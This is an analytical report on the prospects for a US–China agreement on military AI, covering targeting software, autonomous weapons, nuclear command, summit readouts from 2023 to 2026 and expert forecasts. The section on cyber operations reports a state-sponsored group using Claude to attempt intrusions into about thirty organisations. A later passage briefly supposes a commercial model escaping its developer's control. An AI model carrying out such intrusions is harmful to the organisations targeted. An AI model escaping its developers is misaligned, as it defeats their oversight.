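# Prospects for a United States–China Agreement on Military AI Before 2040

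## Military AI and the forms an agreement could take

Military AI is the artificial intelligence that armed forces use, from planning and targeting software to autonomous weapons and cyber operations. The United States and China lead the world in developing AI, and both are building it into their militaries. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a paper by a Harvard study group, worldwide military spending on AI doubled between 2022 and 2023, to an estimated $9.2 billion. China's official plan to modernise its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), by 2035 includes "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and other advanced technology.

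The United States and China have discussed limits on military AI but have announced no signed agreement. Experts have put the chance of one at roughly 16 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. These estimates are hard to interpret without definitions of "military AI" and "agreement."

### Four uses of military AI

Decision-support software gathers intelligence, suggests targets and ranks ways of attacking them, but leaves the choice to a person. The best documented case is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how it works. Computer-vision models scan live satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. The operator picks a box and sees which aircraft or other weapons are within reach, compared by distance, fuel and time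 to strike, and can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell used in the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare 2026) reported that the software also helped them choose the weapons.

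An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons predate modern AI. US warships have carried the Phalanx gun since 1980, and in automatic mode it detects an incoming missile, tracks it and fires. Chinese destroyers carry similar guns. Neither navy is likely to give up its last defence against missiles, so any rule on autonomous weapons has to allow such systems or exclude them from its definition. More recent interest is in drones and other uncrewed vehicles that search for targets over a wide area. In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a command for autonomous warfare under a four-star officer, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that different groups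 use competing definitions of the term "autonomous weapon".

Nuclear command and control covers the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state orders, uses or holds back nuclear weapons. Governments publish very little about AI in this area, and the clearest real case involves older automation. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. AI could enter the same chain at several points, such as reading satellite data, estimating how likely an attack is or proposing a response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) argues that the barriers to such uses are falling, and that the first step is to understand when and how nuclear states might adopt them. The Petrov case also exposes a gap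 in any promise that a human will make the launch decision, because that person can still depend entirely on what the software reports.

In cyber operations, AI can find weaknesses in software, write code to exploit them and move through a victim's network. The US company Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to try to break into about thirty organisations. The model did most of the work, and people made decisions at a few points. The aim was espionage, but the same intrusion can also prepare sabotage, which complicates drafting an agreement. Intelligence agencies also carry out much of this work, so an agreement about armed forces could miss it. US officials have so far treated the matter mainly as a reason to stay ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the lead of American laboratories as the best defence against "dangerous"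 Chinese models, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

### Approving an attack and supervising one

Human control is the requirement that a person make or approve a decision to use force. Governments and experts disagree about how much involvement that takes. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of the US Congress, classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets rather than by how sophisticated the weapon is. With a human "in the loop", the weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. This includes "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves once a person has picked the target. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human "out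 of the loop", the weapon does this without further human intervention.

If the person does nothing, a weapon that needs approval will not attack, but a supervised weapon will. Supervision therefore suits situations in which waiting for approval would be fatal. In an earlier version of its directive on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense allowed supervised weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for a person to approve each response, but not to select people as targets. US policy does not require human approval for every attack, although officials and analysts often cite a "human in the loop" requirement, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

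Loose wording can hide how much control humans would keep. After President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be "involved" in military decisions that use AI, and that no "major" operation should start without a human. An operator with a stop button is involved, but so is a general who authorises a campaign and never sees the individual targets. Somebody would also have to decide which operations are major. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

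Human approval can become cursory. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a post that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites. But 1,000 targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. We can't infer from this how long anyone looked at a given target, because many teams work in parallel and planners prepare target lists before a war. The pace does suggest that a clause requiring "human approval" would mean little unless it also specified the time and information the person must have. A strike on the war's first day hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. US investigators found the United States responsible, according to the New York Times reporting that Klare cites. If Cooper's description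 is accurate, a person approved that strike too, whatever part the software played.

### From statements to treaties

Two governments can record an agreement in several ways. The table lists the main ones from lightest to heaviest.

| Instrument | Signature | Legal force | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel statements | None | None | When each side publishes its own text |
| Joint statement | Usually none | Usually none | On publication |
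| Memorandum of understanding | Yes | Usually none | Usually on signature |
| Executive agreement | Yes | Binding | On signature, or on terms the text sets |
| Treaty | Yes | Binding once in force | After both sides ratify it |

In parallel statements, each government describes the outcome in its own words and can leave out whatever it dislikes. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the White House and the Chinese foreign ministry each published an account after the two presidents met in Washington in September 2026, and that the Chinese account was a single page with few details. In a joint statement, both governments agree to the same wording, so neither can leave something out on its own. The distinction is not always clear. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents pledged "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear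 weapons". Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years* calls this a joint statement, although each government published the pledge in its own account of the meeting.

In a memorandum of understanding, a named official from each side signs a single text, which makes it hard to argue later about what the parties agreed. The memorandum does not by itself create a legal duty, but it can still give officers something specific to review every year. The United States and China already have one, from 2014, on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. At a session in Shanghai in November 2026, the two militaries reviewed how they had carried it out (China Military Online, *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement*, 2026).

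An agreement is legally binding if the parties intend it to be, whatever its title. Breaching a binding agreement violates international law and gives the other side legal grounds to respond, for instance by suspending its own obligations. Binding force therefore has some value, but no court will make a nuclear power comply. A US president can bind the country quickly through an executive agreement, an international agreement that does not need the two-thirds Senate vote required for a treaty. The 1972 US–Soviet agreement on preventing naval incidents took effect on the day the two sides signed it.

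An agreement's obligations begin when it enters into force. For a treaty, this can happen long after signature, or never. US and Soviet leaders signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear missiles in 1979, but the Senate never voted on it and it never entered into force. SALT II would therefore count as a success in a forecast about signature but as a failure in one about binding obligations.

### Limits, confidence-building and the people who talk

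Arms control means agreed limits on the possession, testing, deployment or use of weapons. Examples include a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule that a person must approve every nuclear launch, which would restrict use. Confidence-building measures, such as a hotline or advance notice of a test, reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons. An agreement's legal weight does not determine which kind of measure it contains. For example, a legally binding agreement could establish only a hotline, and an unsigned statement could announce a sweeping ban.

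Most current arrangements between the two countries are confidence-building measures. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as Wu reported. Their militaries also run a yearly working group on crisis communications, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Such steps are easier to agree on because neither side gives up a capability. If an American drone misidentified a Chinese ship, a working hotline might help more in the next hour than a treaty would, but it would not stop either side from fielding such drones.

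Only official dialogue, which diplomats call Track 1, can commit a government. In May 2026 the two presidents agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, two years after the previous round, according to the aisafetychina newsletter's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, brings together scholars and former officials, who can try out definitions that a serving official could not safely propose. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have convened a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, and participants including Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, have published proposals from it.

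### Why two countries matter without a global treaty

No global agreement regulates military AI. In the main attempt to reach one, states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) explain in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the group of government experts works by consensus, so any member can block a result. The group's mandate expires in 2026, and in 2025 its members still disagreed on what an autonomous weapon is and whether new rules are necessary.

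Other states could go ahead without the United States and China, as they did with the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, which neither country joined. At a February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 governments present signed a non-binding list of 20 principles, but the United States and China did not, according to AllMind AI's *US and China Skip AI Governance Declaration at Military Summit*. A global agreement without them would leave out the two militaries best placed to deploy advanced AI at scale.

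A bilateral deal would leave Russia, Israel and every other state free to do as they like. But it would cover the two militaries that plan most directly against each other, give each side something in return for its own restraint, and need only two signatures. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about AI governance up to 2035, and they saw a US–China agreement as the most likely route to a binding one, though CFR calls the prospect dim. The survey covered frontier AI in general, so it is only indirect evidence about a military deal. The two governments sometimes want the same thing. In the UN talks, both insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of autonomous weapons, while most other states wanted to delete it.

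### Two tests

An event counts as an agreement on military AI if it produces a signed text that governs the military use of AI.

The Shenzhen understanding is about the right subject, but the only public account of its terms is Bessent's description. Nobody has produced a signed document, so it fails the first test, as does the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons. A planned memorandum on crisis communication is harder to classify. The two militaries agreed in September 2026 to sign it "as soon as possible", according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua. Once signed, it would pass the first test. The announcement does not mention AI, so the result of the second test would depend on the final wording. The memorandum would pass if it required each side to report accidents with autonomous weapons, but not if it only set up a general hotline that officers might use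 after a drone accident. A treaty on the safety of civilian AI would fail the second test however strict it was. A two-page memorandum that commits both militaries to human approval of nuclear launches, and rules out leaving that decision to AI, would pass both tests even without legal force or inspections.

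## What the two governments have said and agreed since 2023

Between November 2023 and November 2026, AI came up at six meetings between the American and Chinese presidents, and officials held at least one round of talks devoted to it. These meetings and talks have produced no public, signed text on military AI. The record consists mostly of readouts, each government's own account of a meeting. The two governments' readouts contained the same commitment about a military use of AI only once, after the Lima meeting in November 2024.

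### Woodside and Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, after Beijing had suspended most high-level contact between the two militaries for more than a year. According to the White House readout, they agreed on the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems through talks between the two governments. The Chinese readout listed a government dialogue on AI among the results. This first commitment set no date for the talks and had no particular focus on weapons. The presidents did not pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons such as drones and out of the control of nuclear warheads, although the South China Morning Post had reported a few days before the meeting that they would.

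The talks took six months to arrange and were held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the American leaders were the senior director for technology at the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, while the foreign ministry department that handles North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency and the internet regulator supported that department.

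Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the Geneva meeting as focused on military applications. It also describes the delegations as mismatched, since Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. None of the Chinese agencies that Geopolitechs names belongs to the armed forces. If military AI was the main subject, the people who could have explained how the PLA uses it may not have attended.

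The two governments also wanted different things from the talks. According to Geopolitechs, Beijing saw them as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, much like earlier talks on climate. Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing the technology's risks. Afterwards the two sides published separate statements rather than a joint one, and there was no date for a second round. The Americans said they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, calls the outcomes of the dialogue modest.

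The second round of talks never took place. The channel and the State Department post whose holder had helped lead it both ended with the change of administration in January 2025. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how Washington had staffed the channel. If that is right, the talks failed for a mundane reason that could recur whenever a dialogue depends on a few appointees who leave with their president.

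### The Lima pledge on nuclear weapons

In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said that the United States, Britain and France had committed to leaving decisions about nuclear use to humans, and urged China and Russia to do the same. China did so on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment.

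In a second commitment in the readouts, which gets much less attention, the presidents agreed on the need to consider the risks carefully and to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Unlike the nuclear pledge, this applies to every military use of AI. But it is so vague that it is hard to think of a weapon either side would have to give up, or even a test it would have to run.

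The nuclear pledge also required little change from either government. American policy already required a human in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and there was no public evidence that China planned to let software make a launch decision. Washington gained a statement from Xi himself that later negotiators can cite. Neither side defined human control or set up a group to work on it, and Biden left office two months later.

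Before the new dialogue that the two countries agreed to in 2026, Asia Society still called the Lima pledge their only concrete understanding on AI. President Trump does not appear to have withdrawn the pledge. But China did not repeat it in its list of results from the September 2026 summit or in its readouts from Shenzhen, and that omission makes the pledge easier to forget.

### Busan and Beijing

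Trump and Xi met at an air base in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. They mainly discussed trade, including tariffs, rare earths, soybeans and the chemicals used to make fentanyl. In the Chinese readout, Xi named AI as one of several fields in which the two countries could cooperate, along with telecom fraud and infectious disease. Neither government announced a commitment on AI. A few days later Hegseth said that he and China's defence minister, Dong Jun, had agreed to set up military channels to defuse problems as they arose. This agreement was not specifically about AI, but the military memorandum that the two sides promised a year later looks like a continuation of it.

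During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two presidents had "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on it, according to Zhu (2026) in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, an article in the state-run China Daily. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, described the two countries as leading AI powers that needed to work together. Zhu does not single out military use in describing the agreement.

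In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had let more than two years pass since Geneva, given the pace of the technology and the growing number of incidents. Xiao is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

Officials then planned a first session for September, before Xi's visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Bessent was to lead the American side, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, which relied on Reuters reporting. Expectations were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought the two sides might try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model. That definition would cover the most capable general-purpose models. It would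 be useful for an agreement on AI safety but would do little for one on weapons, because an autonomous drone can run on a much smaller model.

It is unclear whether this session took place. The statements from the Washington summit refer to the "next exchange", and Xi spoke there of continuing the dialogue. Both suggest that officials had met at least once.

### Washington, September 2026

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. The main result on AI was a plan for an incident line, which American officials announced before the two leaders met, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis*. They also note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

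According to *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (Li and Yan, 2026), Xinhua's Chinese-language readout, Xi said at the White House on 24 September that on AI the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against one another and should jointly prevent misuse, and that humans must keep control of the technology. Trump said that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it. Neither man mentions weapons in the remarks on AI included in the readout.

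The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published China's list of results as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The seventh item commits the two countries to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The military memorandum appears in a separate paragraph below the eight items, as something the two militaries had agreed to conclude, alongside a promise to keep searching for the remains of missing American servicemembers.

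The American version appeared in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes its passage on AI next to the Chinese one, and the two match almost word for word, which suggests that officials had negotiated the wording. They differ on the date of the next exchange. The Chinese text has "in November 2026", while the American text has "by November", as does Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also differ on the name of the forum, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI.

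Differing terminology is a small obstacle to an agreement. "Superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, which does not describe a drone that picks its own targets. Each government can use the term it prefers in its own statements, but if they ever sign a joint text, they will have to choose one term or at least agree that the two mean the same thing.

More importantly, the published commitment doesn't define an incident or name the offices that would answer a call on the incident channel. The channel could serve for a cyberattack that used AI, a commercial model that escaped its developer's control, or a collision between two uncrewed ships, and these would involve different people on each side. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* compares the channel to a nuclear hotline in its headline, which overstates how developed the channel is at this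 stage. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 with a signed memorandum, whose annex covered the equipment and the cable route.

On the military side, Wu reported that both governments had agreed to speed up work on crisis communications, but attributed the promise to sign a memorandum to the Chinese foreign ministry. Wu found no major breakthrough in the summit as a whole. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, was more positive, and told Wu that the emphasis on working-level contact looked like an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". That is a sensible aim after what happened to the Geneva channel, but it depends on whether officials meet.

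### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met again at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. China published a readout the same day. The English version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The fuller Chinese version, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Both versions record an agreement to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Neither mentions military AI.

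A day later, Bessent claimed that the two sides had reached a military agreement. He told CNBC that it was one of the major achievements of the trip and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. He also used the words "when it says that both sides agree", which might refer to a written document, but people talk loosely on television and no such document has appeared.

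The White House does not appear to have published a readout of the Shenzhen meeting, so the Chinese readout can only be compared with an American interview. The two are compatible but not equivalent. Xi's wording covers all AI, including military AI, but a government could sincerely want AI to stay under human control and still field weapons that choose their own targets, on the grounds that a commander decided where and when to release them. Bessent's version is narrower but would rule out more, at least for "major" operations.

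Xinhua published both versions of the readout before Bessent spoke, so China's silence on the military point is not a denial. But Beijing does not seem to have endorsed Bessent's wording since, and when Udinmwen wrote about the understanding on 28 November, the source was still the US government.

Another document from the same day makes an unpublished text less plausible. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, was also in Shenzhen, and the three leaders issued a joint declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full. Its four points cover United Nations reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. In the last, the leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks.

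The declaration has little substance. It contains no timetable for the dialogue and no plan for arms control talks, and Putin said that it set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Still, it shows that the American and Chinese governments were able to agree on a common text about nuclear weapons that day. It includes no sentence about human control of nuclear use, although one would have fitted easily into the fourth point and Washington and Beijing had accepted such a sentence two years before. Russia may have objected, or perhaps nobody proposed it. The most likely explanation for the military AI agreement is that Trump and Xi discussed the subject, found that they agreed in general terms and went no further, and that Bessent then described the conversation in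 his own words.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) listed chips and export controls among the big disputes that the leaders left unresolved. Bessent insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with the competition over AI. That may be true of a principle as general as human involvement, but a detailed agreement would be harder to keep separate, since China could ask for chips in return.

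Trump also told the APEC leaders that he opposed global regulation of superintelligence, as Moneycontrol's *Trump looks forward to 'historic' trilateral meeting with Xi, Putin* (2026) reported. That doesn't rule out a deal with China alone, which he might prefer to global rules because he enjoys summits with Xi.

### What was still open in early December

By early December 2026, the two governments had made several promises but had not publicly shown that they had kept them. The table summarizes the situation based on public announcements.

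| Promise | Where the leaders made or announced it | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government dialogue on AI | Beijing, then Washington | November 2026 | No public account of a November session |
| Channel for AI incidents | Washington | None | No announcement that it is working |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | Washington | "As soon as possible" | No announcement of a signature |
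| Action plan for "strategic stability" | Shenzhen | None | No published text |
| Three-way dialogue on nuclear risks, with Russia | Shenzhen | None | No date |

The lack of news about the AI dialogue is hard to interpret. Officials may have met quietly, as they seem to have done before the Washington summit. If they did not meet, the two governments missed the only firm date they had set on AI. According to Yang and Wang, Xi said in Shenzhen that communication between the two sides' teams also had to keep up. He may have been complaining about slow progress or using a stock phrase.

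The two militaries have had better opportunities to sign their memorandum. Their officers met in Washington and in Shanghai in November, apparently without signing it. The delay is still short for such a document, and both sides have a reason to finish it because the commitment to do so is public.

Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade will probably take up most of their time. In September they extended their tariff truce by only two months, and AsiaOne expects them to settle the truce's future in Miami, along with planned tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods. Bessent spoke of approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

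If the two governments sign anything military in Miami, it will most likely be the crisis memorandum, because the two militaries have already said they want it. A text on human control is much less likely by then, because there is no public sign that officials have started to define its terms.

### Wider forums

The two governments have also discussed military AI in larger groups of countries, where they have endorsed less over time. The main series of summits on the subject is Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, both countries endorsed a general call to action. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" and China declined. At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, neither signed.

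The United States used the first summit to launch the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding list of good practices. States that endorse it agree, for example, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, to train operators, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China has not. China would gain no concession or credit by endorsing it.

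China has accepted a narrower commitment on human control of nuclear weapons than the United States first proposed. The first version of the American declaration called for human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" made this demanding because it extended the commitment to software that interprets warning data. The United States dropped the passage when it revised the text in November 2023, but similar language returned in the Seoul blueprint. China refused the blueprint in September 2024, then two months later accepted the Lima pledge, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The narrower wording probably helped. The setting may have helped too, since in Lima Xi was dealing with the American president as an equal rather than endorsing a document that American allies had drafted.

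At the United Nations, neither country has pushed for strong rules on autonomous weapons. The United States has argued that the existing laws of war are enough and has resisted a new treaty. China has said since 2018 that it favours a ban, but it defines the banned weapons very narrowly. In a 2022 paper, it proposed to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as weapons that are lethal, work without any human intervention, cannot be switched off once started, kill indiscriminately, and can evolve beyond what humans expect. Hardly any military would want such a weapon, so China could support this ban and still build the drones it has planned.

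The American position has also hardened. In December 2023 the United States voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, while China abstained. In November 2025 the United States voted against a successor resolution in a committee of the Assembly. The separate group of government experts was due to report in November 2026 to a review conference of the conventional weapons convention. The conference also works by consensus, so it could not adopt any rule that Washington or Beijing opposed.

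## Expert forecasts for 2030 and 2040

Experts put the chance of a signed US–China agreement on military AI at 16 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. These probabilities are cumulative, so the 40 percent includes the 16 percent chance of an agreement by 2030.

It is unclear who produced these estimates, when, or what question the respondents were asked. One possible source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) mentions a round on security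 and geopolitics, held some time between December 2025 and April 2026. However, the institute's summaries of the two rounds from April to June 2026 contain no forecast of a US–China agreement, so attributing the estimates to LEAP would be a guess. It is also unclear how much the respondents disagreed, or why the highest and lowest forecasters answered as they did. For now, the two figures are best treated as a rough starting point, to be adjusted in light of other evidence.

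### What would settle the question

Whether an event counts toward a forecast can depend on a single word in the question, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows. The institute asked LEAP when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50 percent chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count under the institute's rules, though many people would call it a restriction on safety grounds, because the question covered only initial releases and Anthropic had already released both models.

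A forecasting question about a US–China deal could have the same problem. The table applies three possible rules to what the two governments have done or promised so far.

| Event | Rule: a signed text on military AI | Rule: a commitment on military AI that both governments publish | Rule: a binding treaty on military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima pledge on nuclear weapons, 2024 | No | Yes | No |
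| Plan for an AI incident channel, September 2026 | No | Only if the channel covers military incidents | No |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | No | No, since only Washington has described it | No |
| Military crisis memorandum, once signed | Only if it covers AI | Only if it covers AI | No |

The experts were probably thinking of something stricter than a published commitment, such as a signature. If a published commitment were enough, the Lima pledge would have settled the question in November 2024, and an estimate of 16 percent would make no sense unless only new commitments counted. Even a stricter rule would need interpretation. If it required a joint text, a judge who followed Brookings in calling the pledge a joint statement might count it.

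An agreement is much less likely if only a treaty counts as one. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that the treaty-based approach of the superpower era is unlikely to work again in a world of three nuclear "peers" with unresolved political disputes. It sees better prospects for cooperation outside traditional arms control, where it notes modest progress. It also suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear domain may have more potential than those in other areas of AI or nuclear policy. Someone who accepted all of this could consistently put the chance by 2030 at 2 percent for a treaty and 15 percent for a short memorandum on nuclear launches.

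Under the signature rule, 16 percent may be a little low. If, for illustration, the two militaries have an 80 percent chance of signing their promised crisis memorandum by the end of 2030, and a signed version has a 15 percent chance of including a clause on military AI, that route alone gives 12 percent. Other kinds of agreement would add to it. The 15 percent is the weaker assumption, since officers may prefer to keep the memorandum simple.

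### The Metaculus question and the CFR survey

Metaculus, a platform that collects and combines predictions, has produced similar numbers for a different question, and the two sets are easily confused. Since March 2024, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) has invited forecasts on whether both countries will sign a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". In mid-2025, the forecast probabilities were 19 percent before 2030, 30 percent before 2035 and 40 percent before 2040.

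The match at 40 percent is not evidence about the chance of a military deal. A treaty that required AI companies to report their largest training runs would count on Metaculus even if it restricted no weapons. A memorandum that kept AI out of nuclear launch decisions would be a real agreement on military AI, but it would not count because it is not a treaty and does not control development. A global treaty that both countries joined would also count, which gives the Metaculus question another way to resolve yes. Some of these differences raise the probability and others lower it, so they could cancel out by chance.

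The Metaculus question is also ambiguous. Its title refers to the two countries being "party" to a treaty, which in law means that the treaty binds them, but the detailed question only requires them to sign it. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, signed SALT II but never became parties to it.

In the survey reported in CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a plurality of respondents named a US–China deal as the most likely route to a binding agreement. They were judging how a binding agreement would come about if there were one, and the survey gives no probability of a US–China deal. Respondents also rated how coherent they expected AI governance to be in 2035. The median rating was 29 out of 100, which is a position on a scale rather than a probability.

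The experts also expected governments and markets to adopt competing standards for frontier models. This forecast is a reason for pessimism about a broad agreement on AI. It matters less for a narrow agreement between two armed forces, because such an agreement would not need common standards for commercial products.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners, conducted between April and July 2026. About 54 percent believed that AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China. The military risk respondents ranked highest was that AI would speed up decisions until human commanders couldn't keep up. These results leave open whether the two countries will reach an agreement, because fear of escalation gives both governments a reason to sign one but can also make each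 more suspicious of the other's promises. The survey is also weak evidence of what Beijing would accept, since 87 percent of the respondents had worked for the US government.

### The chance in any one year

An annual rate makes a long forecast easier to judge. It is the chance that the two governments sign an agreement in a given year if they have not signed one before. If the rate *r* stays the same for *n* years, the cumulative probability is

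P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With P at 16 percent and five years, from the start of 2026 to the end of 2030, *r* comes to about 3.4 percent.

For the 2030s, the forecast has to be restricted to the cases in which nothing has happened by the end of 2030. Imagine 100 possible futures. In 16 of them the governments sign by the end of 2030, and in 40 they sign by the end of 2040. So 24 of the 84 futures that reach 2031 without an agreement get one in the next ten years:

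(0.40 − 0.16) ÷ (1 − 0.16) ≈ 0.29

A 29 percent chance over ten years is about 3.3 percent a year, almost the same as before 2030. The increase from 16 to 40 percent therefore comes almost entirely from the longer period, rather than from growing optimism about the 2030s.

This result depends on what "by 2030" means and when the count starts. For example, the Metaculus question covers treaties signed before 2030, which excludes all of 2030.

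| Start of the count | Deadline | Length | Annual rate implied by 16 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | 5 years | 3.4% |
| January 2026 | End of 2029 | 4 years | 4.3% |
| July 2026 | End of 2029 | 3.5 years | 4.9% |

With the earlier deadline, the experts' forecasts would imply a higher annual chance of an agreement in the next few years than in the 2030s. The Metaculus values show the same pattern, with a chance of about 4.6 percent a year from mid-2025 until 2030 and roughly 3 percent a year after that.

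When experts disagree about the annual chance of an agreement, the rate implied by their combined forecast should fall over time. Suppose one expert puts the chance at 10 percent every year and another at 1 percent. If we trust them equally, our estimate for the first year is 5.5 percent. After five years without an agreement, the second expert looks more credible, and the average weighted by credibility drops to about 4.4 percent, although neither expert has changed their mind. The 16 and 40 percent estimates instead imply a nearly flat rate, which needs some explanation. It could be a side effect of combining medians. The experts might also expect conditions for a deal to improve in the 2030s.

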